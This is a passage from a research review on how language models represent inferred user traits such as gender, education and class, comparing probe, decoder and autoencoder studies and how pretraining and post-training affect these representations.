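Many studies give a model a user's trait outright and then look for the trait in its activations. Holmov and colleagues tested whether a probe trained this way also finds beliefs that a model forms on its own. They put short cues in front of 100 ordinary tasks. One example begins "Hi! I don't have much money" and then asks for an explanation of why people must file tax returns. This gave them 15,000 examples, on which they trained one set of probes. They trained another set on natural conversations, labeled with the model's own guesses, and tested both sets on both kinds of text. The scores are macro F1, for which chance is about 0.34:

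| Model | Cue-trained, on cues | Cue-trained, on natural conversations | Belief-trained, on cues | Belief-trained, on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The researchers conclude that stated traits can produce different representations from the ones that arise in conversation. However, the near-perfect scores are weak evidence that the model represents the user at all. Each trait value had only four cue sentences, and the test examples reused them with new tasks, so a program that memorized the sentences would also score close to 1.

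The drop to about 0.4 is more informative, but several things change at once. The text changes from a one-line declaration to a conversation, and the correct answer changes from the trait in the cue to the model's multiple-choice guess. A trait that is common among the cues may also be rare in the conversations, which could lower a probe's F1 even if the probe ranked users correctly, because its cutoff would be in the wrong place.

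A probe's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen member of a category higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so it doesn't depend on a cutoff. On natural conversations, cue-trained probes had an AUC of about 0.66, compared with 0.92 for belief-trained probes and 0.5 for chance. A bad cutoff therefore explains little of the failure. The cue-trained probes learned only a little that carries over to natural conversations.

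Transfer worked better from beliefs to cues. Belief-trained probes reached between 0.58 and 0.72 on the cues, though they were not trained on them. This suggests that stated and inferred traits share some representation in the model, and that a probe trained on cues tends to miss it because the cue sentences offer an easier signal. Similarly, Choi and colleagues' decoder transferred to new kinds of text better than linear probes trained on the same synthetic examples. SynthSys also states traits outright, so such data can still be useful for training, but the decoder received activations from the user's question and not from the statement itself, which removed the easiest shortcut.

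The problem may be smaller for the Harvard probes, since their role-played users gave many hints but seldom a bare declaration.

### Decoders that list concepts or write freely

A decoder's answer normally comes with no indication of what it is based on. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by restricting what the decoder receives. An encoder, without access to the question, reduces each word's activations to the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts, and the decoder answers using only those concepts. The researchers trained it on SynthSys without the gender and age examples, then tested it on those two traits. It did about as well as a decoder with access to the full activations.

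Readers can look up the concepts behind an answer, but they still have to interpret them. In one example, a system prompt revealed the user was male, and he asked about hormonal imbalances. The relevant concepts included one for the name "Jeff" and one for "Luis". These could be parts of a general representation of men, or loose associations with men's names.

Natural language autoencoders go further and do without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together at Anthropic. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training reduces

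‖original activation − reconstructed activation‖²

so the text has to carry information about the activation. The resulting descriptions mention users' gender or occupation when the context allows an inference. An unprompted mention is better evidence than an answer to a direct question, because a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" gives the decoder something plausible to say. In one case, descriptions that kept mentioning Russian helped the researchers find out why Claude had answered an English message in that language.

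The descriptions also contain many invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims were more often true if they recurred at several neighboring words.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. A separate model could still use the same descriptions to answer classification questions about the text, such as what its topic or sentiment was, with 79% to 86% accuracy. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models,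 unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas the Anthropic team had found that the rate stayed roughly constant.

A false description can still be useful because the training rewards reconstructing the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction requires only enough information to identify the activation, which a wrong description can also provide. If the verbalizer always wrote "retired" for one kind of student, the reconstructor could learn that "retired" stood for that kind of student and reconstruct the activation just as accurately.

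Lek and colleagues, though, count a claim as supported only if the text states or implies it, so their figures may overstate the problem for user models. A model's belief about its user may go beyond the text or contradict it. If a model mistakes an American tourist for a resident of France, for example, a correct report of that belief could count as an invention.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested descriptions of a model's activations against known facts about writers. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of bloggers and the native language of people who had written English essays. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations therefore appear to contain information about a writer that the model doesn't use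 when asked. However, the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, may have gained some of this skill from its own training, and the study tested judgments about people who wrote documents, not users in a conversation.

Better autoencoders did not improve the results for age. Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was also less accurate at judging the bloggers' age from the text than at judging the essay writers' native language, so Qwen's activations may contain little information about age. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by rewarding true ones briefly at the end of training. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

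### Only post-trained models

Like the earlier probe studies, all of these readings of user beliefs come from post-trained models, so they don't show what effect post-training had. The similarity between Llama, Qwen and OLMo could come from pretraining on much the same web text or from training all three to be helpful assistants. The default assumption of good intentions could also come from either source.

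Asking a base model the same questions would not show whether post-training changed what the model infers about users. Llama-3.1-70B's score of 6% on multiple-choice questions about gender looks like avoidance, but a base model might score badly for a different reason, such as never having learned to answer in the required format. The methods for finding beliefs have the same weakness, because they rely on follow-up questions and multiple-choice questions, and post-training changes how a model answers them. A difference in measured beliefs could therefore come from how the two models answer rather than from what they believe.

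Researchers would also need a decoder that works equally well on both versions. If they train one decoder for each, the decoders may differ in accuracy. If they use the chat model's decoder on the base model, a low score may mean only that the activations have shifted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders, trained on post-trained versions of Claude, also seemed to work on the pretrained model, but they did not study this carefully.

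*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which verbalizers trained on four original models were applied to copies trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead gave the verbalizer the difference between each copy's activations and the original's, and recovered the secret word for most of the copies. The same approach could show what post-training adds to a user model, although turning a base model into an assistant changes far more than teaching it to keep one word secret.

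## Which words prompt an inference, and what pretraining contributes

Few users tell a chatbot their gender or income, but many mention a job, sign a message or add an emoji. Researchers can test which of these cues affect the user model by changing one at a time and checking what a probe outputs. The results also matter for judging what post-training changes, because a model could learn from pretraining text alone that most nurses are women.

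### Names, jobs and tastes

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) studied four open models: Mistral's Magistral 24B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and the much smaller OLMo2-1B. They trained probes for gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor) on 2,500 short messages in which users stated all three. Each message also mentioned someone with different traits, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so that the probes would learn to distinguish the user's traits from other people's. The probes had an AUC of at least 0.99 on the three larger models and 0.92 on OLMo.

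The researchers then applied the same probes to messages with only an indirect cue. On Magistral, the AUC was 0.99 for telling common male first names from female ones, and 0.98 for telling surnames common among Black Americans from those common among White Americans. They also compared the probes' scores for 50 occupations with US workforce statistics. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

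| Model | Gender score and share of women | Class score and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

The test of tastes used 59 items, such as sports, foods and vehicles, which 398 Americans had rated in an earlier survey. GPT-OSS put pairs of items in the same order as the survey about 80% of the time for gender and race and 68% for class, compared with 50% for guessing. For class, the figure was 89% for vehicles but only 51% for clothes.

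Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on stated traits transfer poorly to natural conversations. These probes transferred well, but to messages such as "My name's Connor, nice to meet you", which contain little except the cue. In *It's How You Ask*, where the name was only a sign-off, probes identified the gender it implied much less reliably, and the name had no effect on the model's outputs. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, earlier dialogue and explicit labels as signals of the same group, and finds that they lead to inconsistent conclusions. A finding about names therefore may not hold for other signs of the same trait.

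### Where the associations come from

OLMo's training text is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could check whether the model's associations match it. From a random sample of 10 billion tokens, they drew a thousand passages for each occupation and sport, and GPT-5 labeled the gender of the person in each passage. The share of women in the passages correlated with the probe's gender scores for OLMo at 0.795 for occupations and 0.776 for sports, which means it accounts for about 63% and 60% of the variation in those scores. The other three models' gender scores for occupations also matched the proportions in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that many developers use for pretraining.

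This points to pretraining as the source. In text where most plumbers are men, "he" follows "plumber" more often than "she" does, so training a model to predict text directly rewards learning the association. The similarity between models from French, Chinese and American developers is also consistent with this, since the models probably learned from much of the same web text.

A correlation can't establish what pretraining contributes, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge. Web text, the US workforce and popular stereotypes resemble each other, and post-training data can contain the same associations. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found that most of the 15 occupations it studied appeared mainly with men in OLMo 3's instruction-tuning data. A model could therefore have learned the association in either pretraining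 or post-training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't specify whether their OLMo2-1B was the base model or the chat version, and their other three models had been post-trained.

Pretraining text can cause models to associate professions with a gender. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the gender of pronouns in pretraining documents that mention stereotyped professions. Models trained on the altered documents showed a smaller gap in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it. This held for two model sizes, and for professions stereotyped as male and as female. However, the experiment tested sentences about other people, not inferences about a user.

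### Editing one feature of a message

*What gives you away*, a blog post from August 2026, covers writing style as well as content. It takes 48 neutral messages on everyday topics such as travel, cooking and money, and changes one feature at a time to produce 520 pairs. It then measures how much each change shifts the outputs of probes for age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

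Emojis had the clearest effect on predicted gender. Adding one moved the probe's raw score by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for a random edit. It changed the prediction in 15% of messages, always from male to female. The effect was almost as large when the emoji was in the middle of the message, so it did not depend on the emoji being next to the last token, where the probe takes its reading.

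More complex grammar raised the predicted education. Typos, missing punctuation and lowercase writing tended to lower it, but they changed the predicted level in only 7% to 8% of pairs. Slang affected the predicted gender, socioeconomic status and mood. British spelling and expanded contractions had almost no effect on any predicted trait. Luxury words such as "five-star" changed the predicted socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, while budget words such as "cheapest" did so in 1 of 16.

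The author retrained the probes on three other chat models, from the Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, and repeated the test. Across the 50 combinations of edit and trait, the rank correlations with the first model were between 0.88 and 0.92, and all 31 effects compared had the same direction in every model. The sizes of the effects varied more. Relative to random edits, the effect of emojis on inferred gender was less than half as strong in two of the three models as in the first.

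The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probes replicate those of Chen and colleagues and were trained on conversations in which GPT-3.5 played the users. If GPT-3.5 used more emojis when it played women, a probe trained on those conversations would associate emojis with women, whichever model it was applied to. The word-count classifier that Garg trained on the same conversations could be used to check this. If it responded to the 520 pairs in the same way as the probes, the results might reflect GPT-3.5's role-playing more than the models' beliefs about users. The study is also one person's work on small models, the largest of which has 9 billion parameters.

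### How a default and a cue combine

The gender probe gave a 94% probability that the user was male when the message had no clues about gender. "As a dad of three" raised this to 99.6%, while "as a mum of three" lowered it only to 50%. One reader of the post suspected a flaw in the method, since "mum" plainly identifies a woman.

The figures make more sense as log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

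For the probes described earlier, this is the raw score w · x + b, before σ turns it into a probability. The effect of a phrase is the change in log-odds from the neutral message:

| Message | Probability of "male" | Odds | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 94% | 16 to 1 | 2.75 | |
| "As a dad of three" | 99.6% | 249 to 1 | 5.5 | +2.75 |
| "As a mum of three" | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | −2.75 |

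"Mum" divides the odds of "male" by about 16, just enough to cancel the default, and the other phrase multiplies them by about the same factor. If the default had been 50%, "mum" would have lowered the probability of "male" to 6%. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the log-odds before it plus a term for the strength of the evidence.

The calculation also shows why counting changed predictions can mislead. An emoji with the average effect, 0.62 toward "female", lowers the log-odds of "male" from 2.75 to 2.13, which is still a probability of 89%. The 15% of messages where the prediction changed must have started closer to the boundary or moved further than average. Similarly, "cheapest" may move the socioeconomic score as much as "five-star" does, but from a starting point further from the next category. The author suggests that the difference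 between the two words might come from the training text or from the people involved in RLHF, but the counts don't establish that one word has a stronger effect.

It is unclear how much of the male default comes from the model. A commenter suggested that it could come from the probe, whose constant b depends on its training data. The author replied that the training data had equal numbers of men and women. This balance doesn't rule out the commenter's explanation, because a single neutral question is very different from the training conversations, in which someone plays a man or a woman. When the author asked the model directly for the user's gender after one neutral message, it answered "male" 78% of the time, compared with 85% for the probe in the same set of experiments. The model itself therefore seems to assume users are male, though perhaps less than the probe suggests.

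A real message may contain several cues. If each adds its own change to the activations, their effects on a probe's log-odds also add up, because the log-odds are a weighted sum of the activations. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether the changes add in five instruction-tuned models, using conversations with cues to race, gender or age, or to two of them at once. They tried to reconstruct the change from two cues as a weighted sum of the changes from each cue alone. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the best weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80, while exact addition would give 1 for both. Across all the models and pairs of traits, the reconstruction was far from perfect but better than using either cue alone.

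Two cues together shifted the models' film recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects. Adding log-odds so predicts a model's answer poorly, though it approximates a probe's output reasonably well.

### A fact about the user or a word in the conversation

The probe's output was 97% male for "My husband and I" and 95% male for "My wife and I", but "I have a husband" moved it toward female. Mentioning a brother, a sister or a named person also tended to shift the user's predicted gender toward that person's. In these cases, the probe seems to respond to a gendered word regardless of whom it describes.

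*Guilt by Association* (2026) describes a similar effect in nine models' answers about a person in a short scene. Mentioning a concept associated with women or men changed the gender the models assumed, even if the person had no connection to the concept. The effect was 73% as large as when the person was directly involved with it. Base models also shifted toward the stereotyped pronoun, so the effect does not depend on post-training.

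The results for occupations are ambiguous. A probe that gives a female score to "I'm a nurse" may be detecting the model's inference that the user is probably a woman, or only the association of "nurse" with women. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's training messages include neighbors who contrast with the user, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. Comparing the probe's scores for "I'm a nurse" and "my neighbor is a nurse" could test it.

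Another check would use one of Laubrock's text baselines, a probe on the average of the tokens' vectors before the network processes them. If that baseline ordered the occupations equally well, the association would already be in the vectors for the individual words. That is plausible, since much older systems with one fixed vector per word contained similar stereotypes.

### What base models already contain

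Studies of people mentioned in a text show more directly what is present before post-training. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, included one base model, OLMo-7B. They used nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he" to find a gender direction, then measured where 470 first names fell along it. A name's position was enough to classify it as mostly female or mostly male 81% of the time, compared with 56% for a random direction. Mentioning a stereotypically female job moved names toward the female end. In three instruction-tuned models, the job had less effect on strongly gendered names than on other names, while in OLMo-7B it moved the strongly gendered names too. This difference can't be attributed to post-training, because the study included only one base model and it came from a different developer.

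*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compares the gender associated with 220 occupations in the pretraining text of an earlier OLMo model and in the outputs of its base and post-trained versions. In the pretraining text, only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The base model's output closely followed the text, but its share of women was 8.5 percentage points lower on average. After instruction tuning, the share was 10.5 points higher than in the pretraining text, and after DPO it was 27 points higher.

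From the base model to the DPO version, women's share rose by 58 percentage points in architecture and engineering, but by only 17 in construction. Post-training raised women's share overall and changed some of the differences between occupations, but manual jobs remained mostly male.

Gadhia and colleagues found a similar rise in OLMo 3 when they asked for stories about workers without specifying gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The job mattered far more than the stage of training, since the difference between a secretary and a carpenter is about 7.2 in log-odds, while the total shift from the base model is about 1.1. Neither the occupation mentions nor the small surplus of female words in the instruction-tuning data explains the rise. In both studies,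 the base model continued a text while the later versions followed an instruction, so some of the change may come from the prompts.

Models associate names and jobs with gender before any post-training, and base models use these associations when they write about people. The evidence is weaker for emojis, grammar and price words, because the minimal-pair study tested only post-trained models. For the same reason, that study can't show which training stage produced the male default or determined the strength of each cue. The results for fictional workers can't answer this either, since post-trained OLMo 3 tends to make its characters women, while probes on small chat models classify an unknown user as a man. It is also unknown whether a base model applies these associations to the person writing to it as strongly as a chat model does.

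## Base models and post-trained models compared

As of December 2026, no study appears to have trained probes for users' age, gender, education or similar traits on the same model before post-training and after each stage of it. Researchers have compared how base and post-trained models represent other things, such as whether a statement is true and, in a few studies, emotion. They have also tested how much each version's answers change when a prompt states who someone is. This evidence is indirect, and the results are mixed.

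The direct experiment is feasible because OLMo 3's developers released the model from each training stage, and PRISM provides real conversations from people who reported their traits. The hard part is making the comparison fair.

### Designing a before-and-after test

The simplest design is to train a separate probe on each version of the model, using the same conversations and reported traits, and test both probes on users who weren't in the training data. Researchers should use a third group of users to choose which layer to probe, because a model has dozens of layers and the best layer's score on the test users would partly reflect luck if it were chosen on those same users.

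The text baseline is the same for both versions because they read the same conversations. If both probes score below it, a difference between them may only mean that one version keeps more of the wording at the token the probe reads. Garg discusses a stricter measure to address this, in which researchers train one classifier on the word counts alone and another on the word counts plus the activations. The gain from adding the activations is the model's contribution.

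Chat models are trained with markers around each message, which a base model may not have learned to interpret. If each version gets its usual format, a difference between the probe results could come from the markers rather than from post-training. Researchers can instead give both versions transcripts with and without the markers, and look for differences that appear in both formats. They should also read the activations both at the end of the user's message and at the last token before the answer, because post-training may affect the two differently.

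Probes trained separately on each version measure how well a trait can be read from it, but not whether the two versions represent the trait in the same way. To test that, researchers can apply the base model's probe, unchanged, to the post-trained model. If the probe fails, that doesn't prove the information is gone. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tracked how well probes could read a fact from the prompt while OLMo 3 7B went through reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe trained on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Probes retrained at each step fell only to 0.792, so the base model's probe made the loss look about twice as large.

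Asking both versions about the user is an even less reliable comparison. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested three base models on multiple-choice questions, and all three chose the first option for at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. A base model that always answers "male" because that option comes first may still have inferred the user's gender. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a numerical example that also works for gender. Suppose a model's score for "male" is always 0, and its score for "female" is −1 when the user is a woman and −2 when the user is a man. The model always answers "male", but it gives "female" a probability of 27% for women and 12% for men, which is enough to tell them apart perfectly. Researchers should therefore compare the probabilities of all the options, with the order shuffled, not just the top answers.

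Steering tests whether the two versions use a trait to the same extent. The push has to be equally strong in both, and activations in one version may be larger than in the other. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, scale it to the model they are steering:

new activation = old activation + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

Here v is the trait's direction, ‖v‖ is its length, μ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, and c sets the strength of the push. With c = 0.1, the push is a tenth of the average activation length in either version.

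Steering may affect a base model and its post-trained version differently simply because one is easier to steer. Ravulapalli and Chadha steered Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, toward the correct answer on questions it had gotten wrong. This repaired 9 of 324 errors early in pretraining and 241 of 271 at the end. Steering by the same amount in random directions repaired 5 and 21, respectively. A test of user traits also needs to steer both versions in random directions, and ideally to include a second trait that post-training isn't expected to affect.

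### An invented example

Suppose researchers run this test for whether users have a university degree, with 1,000 test users. The figures in the table are invented. The last column gives the share of the headroom that each probe recovers, where headroom is the range between the text baseline and a perfect score.

| Test (invented figures) | Accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts alone | 0.80 | 0% |
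| Base model, its own probe | 0.86 | 30% |
| Post-trained model, its own probe | 0.94 | 70% |
| Post-trained model, base model's probe, if the direction survived | 0.92 | 60% |
| Post-trained model, base model's probe, if it did not | 0.81 | 5% |

A perfect score is probably impossible, so the true shares are likely higher. But the post-trained model adds 0.14 to the baseline and the base model adds 0.06, a ratio of 2.3 to 1 regardless of the highest achievable score. The ratio does depend on the baseline, and would be 5 to 1 if a better word counter scored 0.84.

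If the probe trained on the base model scores 0.92 on the post-trained model, it works better there than on the base model. In that case, post-training has kept the probe's direction and separated graduates from other users more clearly along it.

If the base model's probe scores 0.81 on the post-trained model, it does no better than word counts, since the sampling error with 1,000 users is about one percentage point. This would suggest that the post-trained model represents education differently. A simpler explanation is that post-training shifted every activation by the same amount and left the probe's cutoff in the wrong place. Researchers should first rule this out by checking the AUC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff. They could also test the post-trained model's probe on the base model. If it works well there, the direction it uses existed before post-training, and the base model's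 probe had found a different one.

Neither outcome shows that the post-trained model infers education more accurately, since the information may only have become easier for a probe to read. Training the probes on more labeled examples is one way to check. If the base model's probe reaches 0.94 with ten times as many examples, the base model already contained the information. If it stays at 0.86, and more flexible classifiers do no better, the post-trained model probably infers more.

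Post-training could also change how a model uses a trait without changing how well the model infers it. Suppose every probe scored 0.86 both before and after post-training, but steering toward "graduate" changed 10% of the base model's answers and 30% of the post-trained model's, while steering in random directions changed 5% of both.

### Tracking a fact from the prompt

The best stage-by-stage figures come from OLMo-2-7B, and they concern a simpler kind of inference. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave the model a list that paired each of several names with a task, such as "lock" with "balance" and "mutex" with "queue". Some distracting text followed, and the prompt ended with "The task for lock is:". The researchers drew new pairs at random for every trial, so nothing the model had already learned about the words could help. A probe read the correct task from the activations at the end of the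 prompt.

| Version of OLMo-2-7B | Wrong answers out of 400 | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 194 | 0.787 |
| After instruction tuning | 58 | 0.953 |
| After DPO | 49 | about the same |
| After reinforcement learning | 48 | about the same |

Nearly all of the change came with instruction tuning. The model's answers also came to agree more with the probe, with the rank correlation between their rankings of the possible tasks rising from 0.367 to 0.667.

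The prompt states the pairs outright, so both versions had the same facts. The model became more reliable at carrying the right fact to the end of the prompt. The same could happen with a user's education. A base model might represent the clues in a message but not carry them to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. A probe that reads only the last token would then show a large gain from instruction tuning. However, the result on stated pairs comes from one model, and recalling a stated pair doesn't require inferring anything about a person.

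### Reading a text and preparing an answer

Laubrock's experiment comes closer to inference about a writer, because it asked models to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Probes trained on the base models generally still worked on the post-trained versions when applied to activations at the words of the text, but they worked less well at the point where the answer forms.

New probes could still find the information at the end of the prompt, but after post-training they did worse on at least one collection of texts in four of the six model families. For OLMo-2's list of pairs, accuracy rose. Post-training can therefore make information easier or harder to read just before the answer, depending on the task.

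Laubrock also swapped activations between the base and post-trained versions of models to find out which ones carry the change in the answers. In OLMo 2, the activations at the words of the text carried none of it at any layer. In Apertus, another open model, they carried part of it, but only up to layer 12. In the second half of the network, the change was in the activations after the text.

If user traits behave the same way, post-training has little effect on what a model infers from a message and much more on how the model uses those inferences. However, whether a human wrote a text is an unusual trait to generalize from. It rarely comes up in ordinary conversations, so assistant training does little to reward tracking it, whereas a user's expertise affects many answers.

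### Which directions survive post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base, instruction-tuned and final versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They found a truthfulness direction in each version by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The directions were very similar across versions, and the base model's direction successfully steered the post-trained model.

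The refusal direction, found in the same way from harmful and harmless requests, did change with post-training. The post-trained model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had only limited effect in the post-trained model. That asymmetry would make sense if post-training built the refusal direction from representations the base model already had.

The researchers saw another asymmetry when they moved facts between versions. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced some of its activations with activations from a true statement. If the model then judged the false statement to be true, the transferred activations carried the fact. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training had added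 new ways of representing facts while keeping the old one usable.

User traits might follow either pattern. Gender and education help to predict text, as truth does, so pretraining should favor representing them. Malicious intent may be more like refusal, because it matters most once a model has learned to refuse requests. This suggests that a gender probe trained on a base model would transfer well to the post-trained model and a probe for malicious intent would transfer badly, but nobody seems to have tested this.

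Post-training can preserve a direction and also make it easier for a probe to read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes for truth made fewer errors on every post-trained version of OLMo 3 than on the base model, at both 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and however many labeled examples they had. Together with Du and colleagues' result, this resembles the invented outcome of 0.92, although the two studies used different models. Probes had already become much more accurate during pretraining. With a million labels, their error rate on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.111 in the finished base model.

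*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probes for whether a prompt comes from a test across the training stages of Olmo, and the change again came with instruction tuning. The probe directions for the instruction-tuned, DPO and final reasoning versions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. The base model's direction had a similarity of 0.72 to theirs in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, so the base model's direction was different but clearly related.

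Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results show that cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether a direction still works. They studied directions for the model's own evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. Base models have not learned to follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex who has the trait and let the model continue the story. They then took the average activations for these stories and subtracted the average for stories about an opposite character. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining. These earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining, but they could still steer the final chat model.

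Instruction tuning weakened the effect of steering only for impoliteness, and DPO weakened it for evil and sycophancy. Reinforcement learning made little further difference. Post-training seems to have kept the directions for these traits but reduced their influence on the output.

These traits belong to the character the model plays, not to the user. A base model treats both as characters in a transcript, and if it represents them in similar ways, directions for user traits might also survive post-training. But post-training teaches the model to write the assistant's part and respond to the user's, so the results for the assistant's character may not carry over to the user.

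### When the prompt states an identity

Some researchers tell the model a person's traits instead of having it infer them. Their results are relevant to whether post-training changes how a model uses a trait, though a model may treat stated and inferred traits differently.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, gave Mistral-7B a person's traits, such as an age group and a political party, and asked it to predict that group's answers to questions from a large US opinion survey. Replacing the whole identity moved the predictions only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, compared with an average error of about 0.37. In one example, the answers of people aged 18 to 29 and 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but the model's predictions for the two groups differed by 1.7 points.

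The shift was less than 2% of the error in the base model and 3.9% in the instruction-tuned one. Robbani used a chat format only for the instruction-tuned model, so the difference may not come from post-training. But the base model's output already depended very little on who was answering, so post-training can't be the original cause of this insensitivity.

The activations held more information about the groups than the answers did. Groups that gave similar survey answers also tended to have similar activations, with a rank correlation of up to 0.63 in parts of the base model. Robbani repeated this test on Qwen3-8B-Base and on two versions that other researchers had trained further to imitate human behavior, the second with reinforcement learning. From the base model to the final version, the correlations changed by −0.07 to +0.09, with no consistent direction. This is a rare measurement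 of how a model represents demographic groups before and after further training, but the training was meant to produce a simulated human rather than an assistant.

A larger comparison found a clearer difference between base and instruction-tuned models. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. People who reported their gender, age, race and education had already rated the same texts. The researchers compared each model's ratings with those of a demographic group, first without a profile and then with a prompt telling the model to answer as a member of that group. The profile brought the ratings closer to the group's in 10 of 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it brought them closer in five, made no difference in two and moved them further away in five.

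The base models spread their probability more evenly over the possible ratings, which can improve a score by accident. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model's most likely rating matched the group's most common one. The profiles still helped 10 of 11 base models on this measure and did almost nothing, on average, for the instruction-tuned ones.

That doesn't mean the base models were more accurate about the groups. The table shows results for offensiveness, rated from 0 to 1. The first row shows how far each group's average rating was from the overall average, and the other rows show how far the profile moved the models' ratings.

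| | Black annotators | White annotators | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | +0.052 | −0.018 | 0.070 |
| Base models | +0.005 | −0.070 | 0.075 |
| Instruction-tuned models | +0.080 | −0.026 | 0.106 |

The base models reproduced the difference between the two groups almost exactly, while the instruction-tuned models exaggerated it by about half. However, the base models initially rated the texts as too offensive, and most profiles lowered their ratings, so much of their improvement came from correcting this general error. Black annotators gave higher politeness ratings than White annotators, but both kinds of model raised their politeness ratings more for the White profile.

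The instruction-tuned models started out closer to the human ratings, so a profile had less general error to correct. Telling such a model to answer as a Black annotator made its offensiveness ratings less like those of real Black annotators. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile triggers a stereotype of the group, and they identify instruction tuning as a possible source. Their comparison has the same weakness as Robbani's, because it used the chat format for the instruction-tuned models and plain text for the base models.

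Both studies asked the model to speak as a member of a group, whereas an assistant has to respond to one. A model could exaggerate how Black annotators rate offensive comments and still give the same advice to Black and White users.

### Writing the user's next message

Another way to test what a model expects of its user is to have it write the user's turns. For a base model, this is ordinary text prediction. But when developers instruction-tune a model only on the assistant's answers, the training doesn't directly maintain its ability to predict the user.

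Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, tested 11 post-trained models. Each model answered a question and then wrote the user's next message. Another language model judged whether that message was a genuine follow-up, meaning it reacted to something specific in the conversation. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they rarely wrote genuine follow-ups. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models ranged from 41% for the smallest to 96.8% for the largest, yet their follow-up rates stayed near zero. They often just repeated the original question.

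The ability had not disappeared completely. When the researchers let Qwen3.5-27B choose less likely tokens, its rate on the mathematics problems rose from 0% to 22%. Cutting off the end of the assistant's answer had a larger effect on some models. The rate for GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, rose from 1% to 55%, with responses such as asking the assistant to finish. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at 0% in that test.

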